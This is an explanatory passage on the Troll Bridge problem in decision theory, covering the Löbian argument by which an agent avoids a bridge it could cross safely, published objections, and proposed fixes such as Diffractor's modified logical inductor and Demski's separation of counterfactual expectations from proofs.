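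The agent knows its own code and the troll's, and it assigns probability 1 to anything it has proved. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of exploration or the chicken rule. Let X be the statement "if I cross today, I get −10". The agent can reason as follows.

1. Suppose that X is provable, and that I cross today.

2. Because I believe what I can prove, I expected −10 from crossing and 0 from the stream. I therefore didn't cross because it looked better.

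3. I must have crossed because I was exploring or because I had given crossing a probability of zero. (If my logic is inconsistent, it proves everything, including that I won't cross, so the chicken rule applies.)

4. In both cases, the troll blows up the bridge and I get −10.

5. So if X is provable, crossing gives −10, which means that X is true.

6. I have now proved "if X is provable, then X is true". By Löb's theorem, I can prove X.

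The agent now expects −10 from crossing, so it crosses only on exploration days, when the troll blows up the bridge. Its experience is consistent with its proof. But if it had crossed on any other day because crossing looked good, it would have earned 10.

The argument holds for a loss of any size. If the agent lost only a millionth of a point by being blown up, it would still give up 10 points to avoid it. It doesn't weigh the risk, because it is certain that the troll will blow up the bridge.

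A good starting belief does not help either. Demski argues that an exploring agent with a logical inductor could cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop crossing. A proof sketch in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* reaches the same conclusion for the two-stage agent, because choosing the policy at an earlier stage only delays when the agent finds the proof.

### Is the reasoning faulty?

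Eisenstat's original version, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has no exploration. Action 1 gives a reward of 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 always gives 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove that action 1 gives 10. It never can, because a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, but it can prove that action 1 would not give 10. Eisenstat calls this reasoning "causally backwards". The proof search causes the action, but the agent reasons from the action back to what the search must have found.

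Demski accepts that an agent that insists on proof will avoid a bridge whose safety it can't prove, but its certainty that the bridge would blow up seems wrong. An agent that can weigh probabilities has less excuse for staying away, since it could treat crossing as a good bet. Demski therefore thinks this version shows an outright mistake, unlike the ordinary learner's failure.

Some readers defended the reasoning. One argued that an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is good, and so must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The agent is therefore right to expect an explosion. Demski replied with an example from chess. A player sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves, but believes that only bad players put their queen in danger. The player concludes that making the sacrifice would mean they are a bad player who will probably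 spoil the checkmate, and so rejects a winning move.

After further discussion, Demski conceded that a move can be real evidence of poor play, and that it makes sense to expect more mistakes after it. The reasoning is circular only if the move looks bad solely because the player expects mistakes to follow. Demski could imagine accepting the argument for an agent that needs proof, but still thought it completely wrong for one that can take a calculated risk.

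Another reader distinguished between observing the agent and being the agent. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, because this agent crosses only for bad reasons. But the agent is deciding whether to cross, so it should consider what crossing would cause. Demski agreed with this distinction, which explains why the agent's belief can be an accurate prediction and still be a bad basis for deciding whether to cross.

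There were also technical objections.

- The first version of the proof seems to depend on what the agent does when it finds no useful proof. If it crosses by default, the argument fails. Demski answered that the troll could treat a default crossing as a dumb reason too, and that an agent's good sense shouldn't depend on such a detail.

- The first version also applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, which is not valid in general. The proof above avoids this problem, because it applies the theorem only after it has dropped both assumptions.

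- A real agent can search only a limited number of proofs, and Löb's theorem in its usual form doesn't cover such a search. Demski pointed to Critch's work on a bounded version, although a limited search might still miss the relevant proof.

Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends Löb's theorem to programs with limited computing resources. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies the bounded theorem to a program that cooperates if it can prove, within a length limit, that the other player will cooperate. When two copies of the program play each other and the limit is high enough, each finds the proof and both cooperate. Here too the proof makes its own conclusion true, but the result is good for both players. So limiting an agent's reasoning doesn't by itself protect it at the bridge.

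One reader proposed that the agent stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof, or return to its earlier beliefs after finding it. Demski replied that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop before its other beliefs had become reliable. Returning to its earlier beliefs may also fail, because the agent needs to remember enough to avoid the same line of thought, and what it remembers may reveal the conclusion.

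### Attempts to cross the bridge

Diffractor changed the logical inductor so that the argument no longer works. In the usual design, a proof of X lets traders bet heavily on X without risk, so the agent soon believes X. The new design limits how many shares each trader can buy or sell, even when a proof guarantees a profit. A rich trader can then keep betting that crossing will turn out well. If a proof appeared that crossing leads to disaster, the agent would not believe it, so step 2 of the argument fails and Löb's theorem no longer applies.

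The agent in this version earns 1 for crossing, 0.5 for staying away and 0 if the bridge blows up. The rich trader tries to keep the expected value of crossing above 0.505. Diffractor shows that the trader probably succeeds if it starts with enough money and the proofs about past rounds don't arrive in a misleading order. One step of the argument depends on an unproved but very plausible claim that a gambler with less money and worse odds than an opponent will almost never catch up. Diffractor calls the design "horribly hacky" and expects a proper solution to work without exploration steps.

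Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, finds this approach interesting but unprincipled. The agent crosses only because its beliefs follow logic loosely, so making its beliefs more accurate would make its decisions worse.

Demski instead proposes that the agent should learn from experience what each action would cause, and keep these expectations separate from what it can prove. An agent that has often crossed safely can still expect 10 even if it assumes there is a proof that crossing gives −10. It may then cross because crossing looks good, so step 2 fails and the agent never proves that crossing gives −10. A reader objected that such an agent ignores conclusive evidence. Demski replied that any solution must give up something of this kind, because an agent whose expectations always follow its proofs will refuse to cross.

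The two kinds of expectation should still agree in practice. Demski argues that if what an agent thinks an action would cause differs from what it expects given that it takes the action, someone could offer it bets that guarantee a loss. But keeping the two expectations separate can prevent learning. For example, in a version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque one holds $10 or nothing. The agent believes that taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking one. It takes one box as an experiment and gets $10. It concludes that both boxes would have paid $11, when in fact they would have paid $1. It can keep this belief indefinitely, because it never sees what the other choice would have paid in that round.

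This is the $5 and $10 problem again, in an agent designed to pass Troll Bridge. Demski suggests adding more rules for what an agent may believe about untaken actions, or designing conditional bets that the market cancels in the usual way but that do not automatically follow proofs, though he does not fully work out either idea in the post.

Demski also wants to replace forced exploration with experiments that the agent itself considers worthwhile. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that crossing always gains 10 points, and that otherwise it always loses 10. With 1,000 days ahead, the possible loss from one test averages 9 points and the possible gain averages about 1,000, so the agent tries the bridge. If the troll punishes the test, the agent loses 10 points and stops, whereas the epsilon-greedy learner loses about 500. The agent still doesn't learn that it could cross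 safely. Its advantage over the epsilon-greedy learner is greater when an experiment could be fatal.

Like AIXI, this agent can still miss good options because it wrongly predicts that they are dangerous. Demski expects that any learning guarantee would have to assume that the environment contains no traps or that a human warns the agent about any traps.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) still requires an agent to experiment, but by testing hypotheses that promise a certain reward. A rational agent must test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that deliver what they promise. The theory covers agents that cannot work out all the logical consequences of what they know, including agents that play against others who predict them. But a troll that could recognise the tests could presumably make the hypothesis "cross and earn 10" fail every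 time.

It is unclear whether Troll Bridge matters for practical systems. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) lists it among the weaknesses an opponent might exploit in a highly capable AI system. An agent is vulnerable to spurious proofs if it accepts proofs about its own next action, and to Troll Bridge if it is willing to defy them. Demski considers a deliberate attack of this kind a low priority and uses the problem mainly to test theories of decision-making. In the later post's discussion, Demski finds it plausible that reinforcement learners, including infra-Bayesian ones, would cross the bridge without difficulty because they would discard hypotheses that led them to refuse. A troll that punishes exploration is a more practical concern for such learners, since it only needs to recognise when they are exploring.
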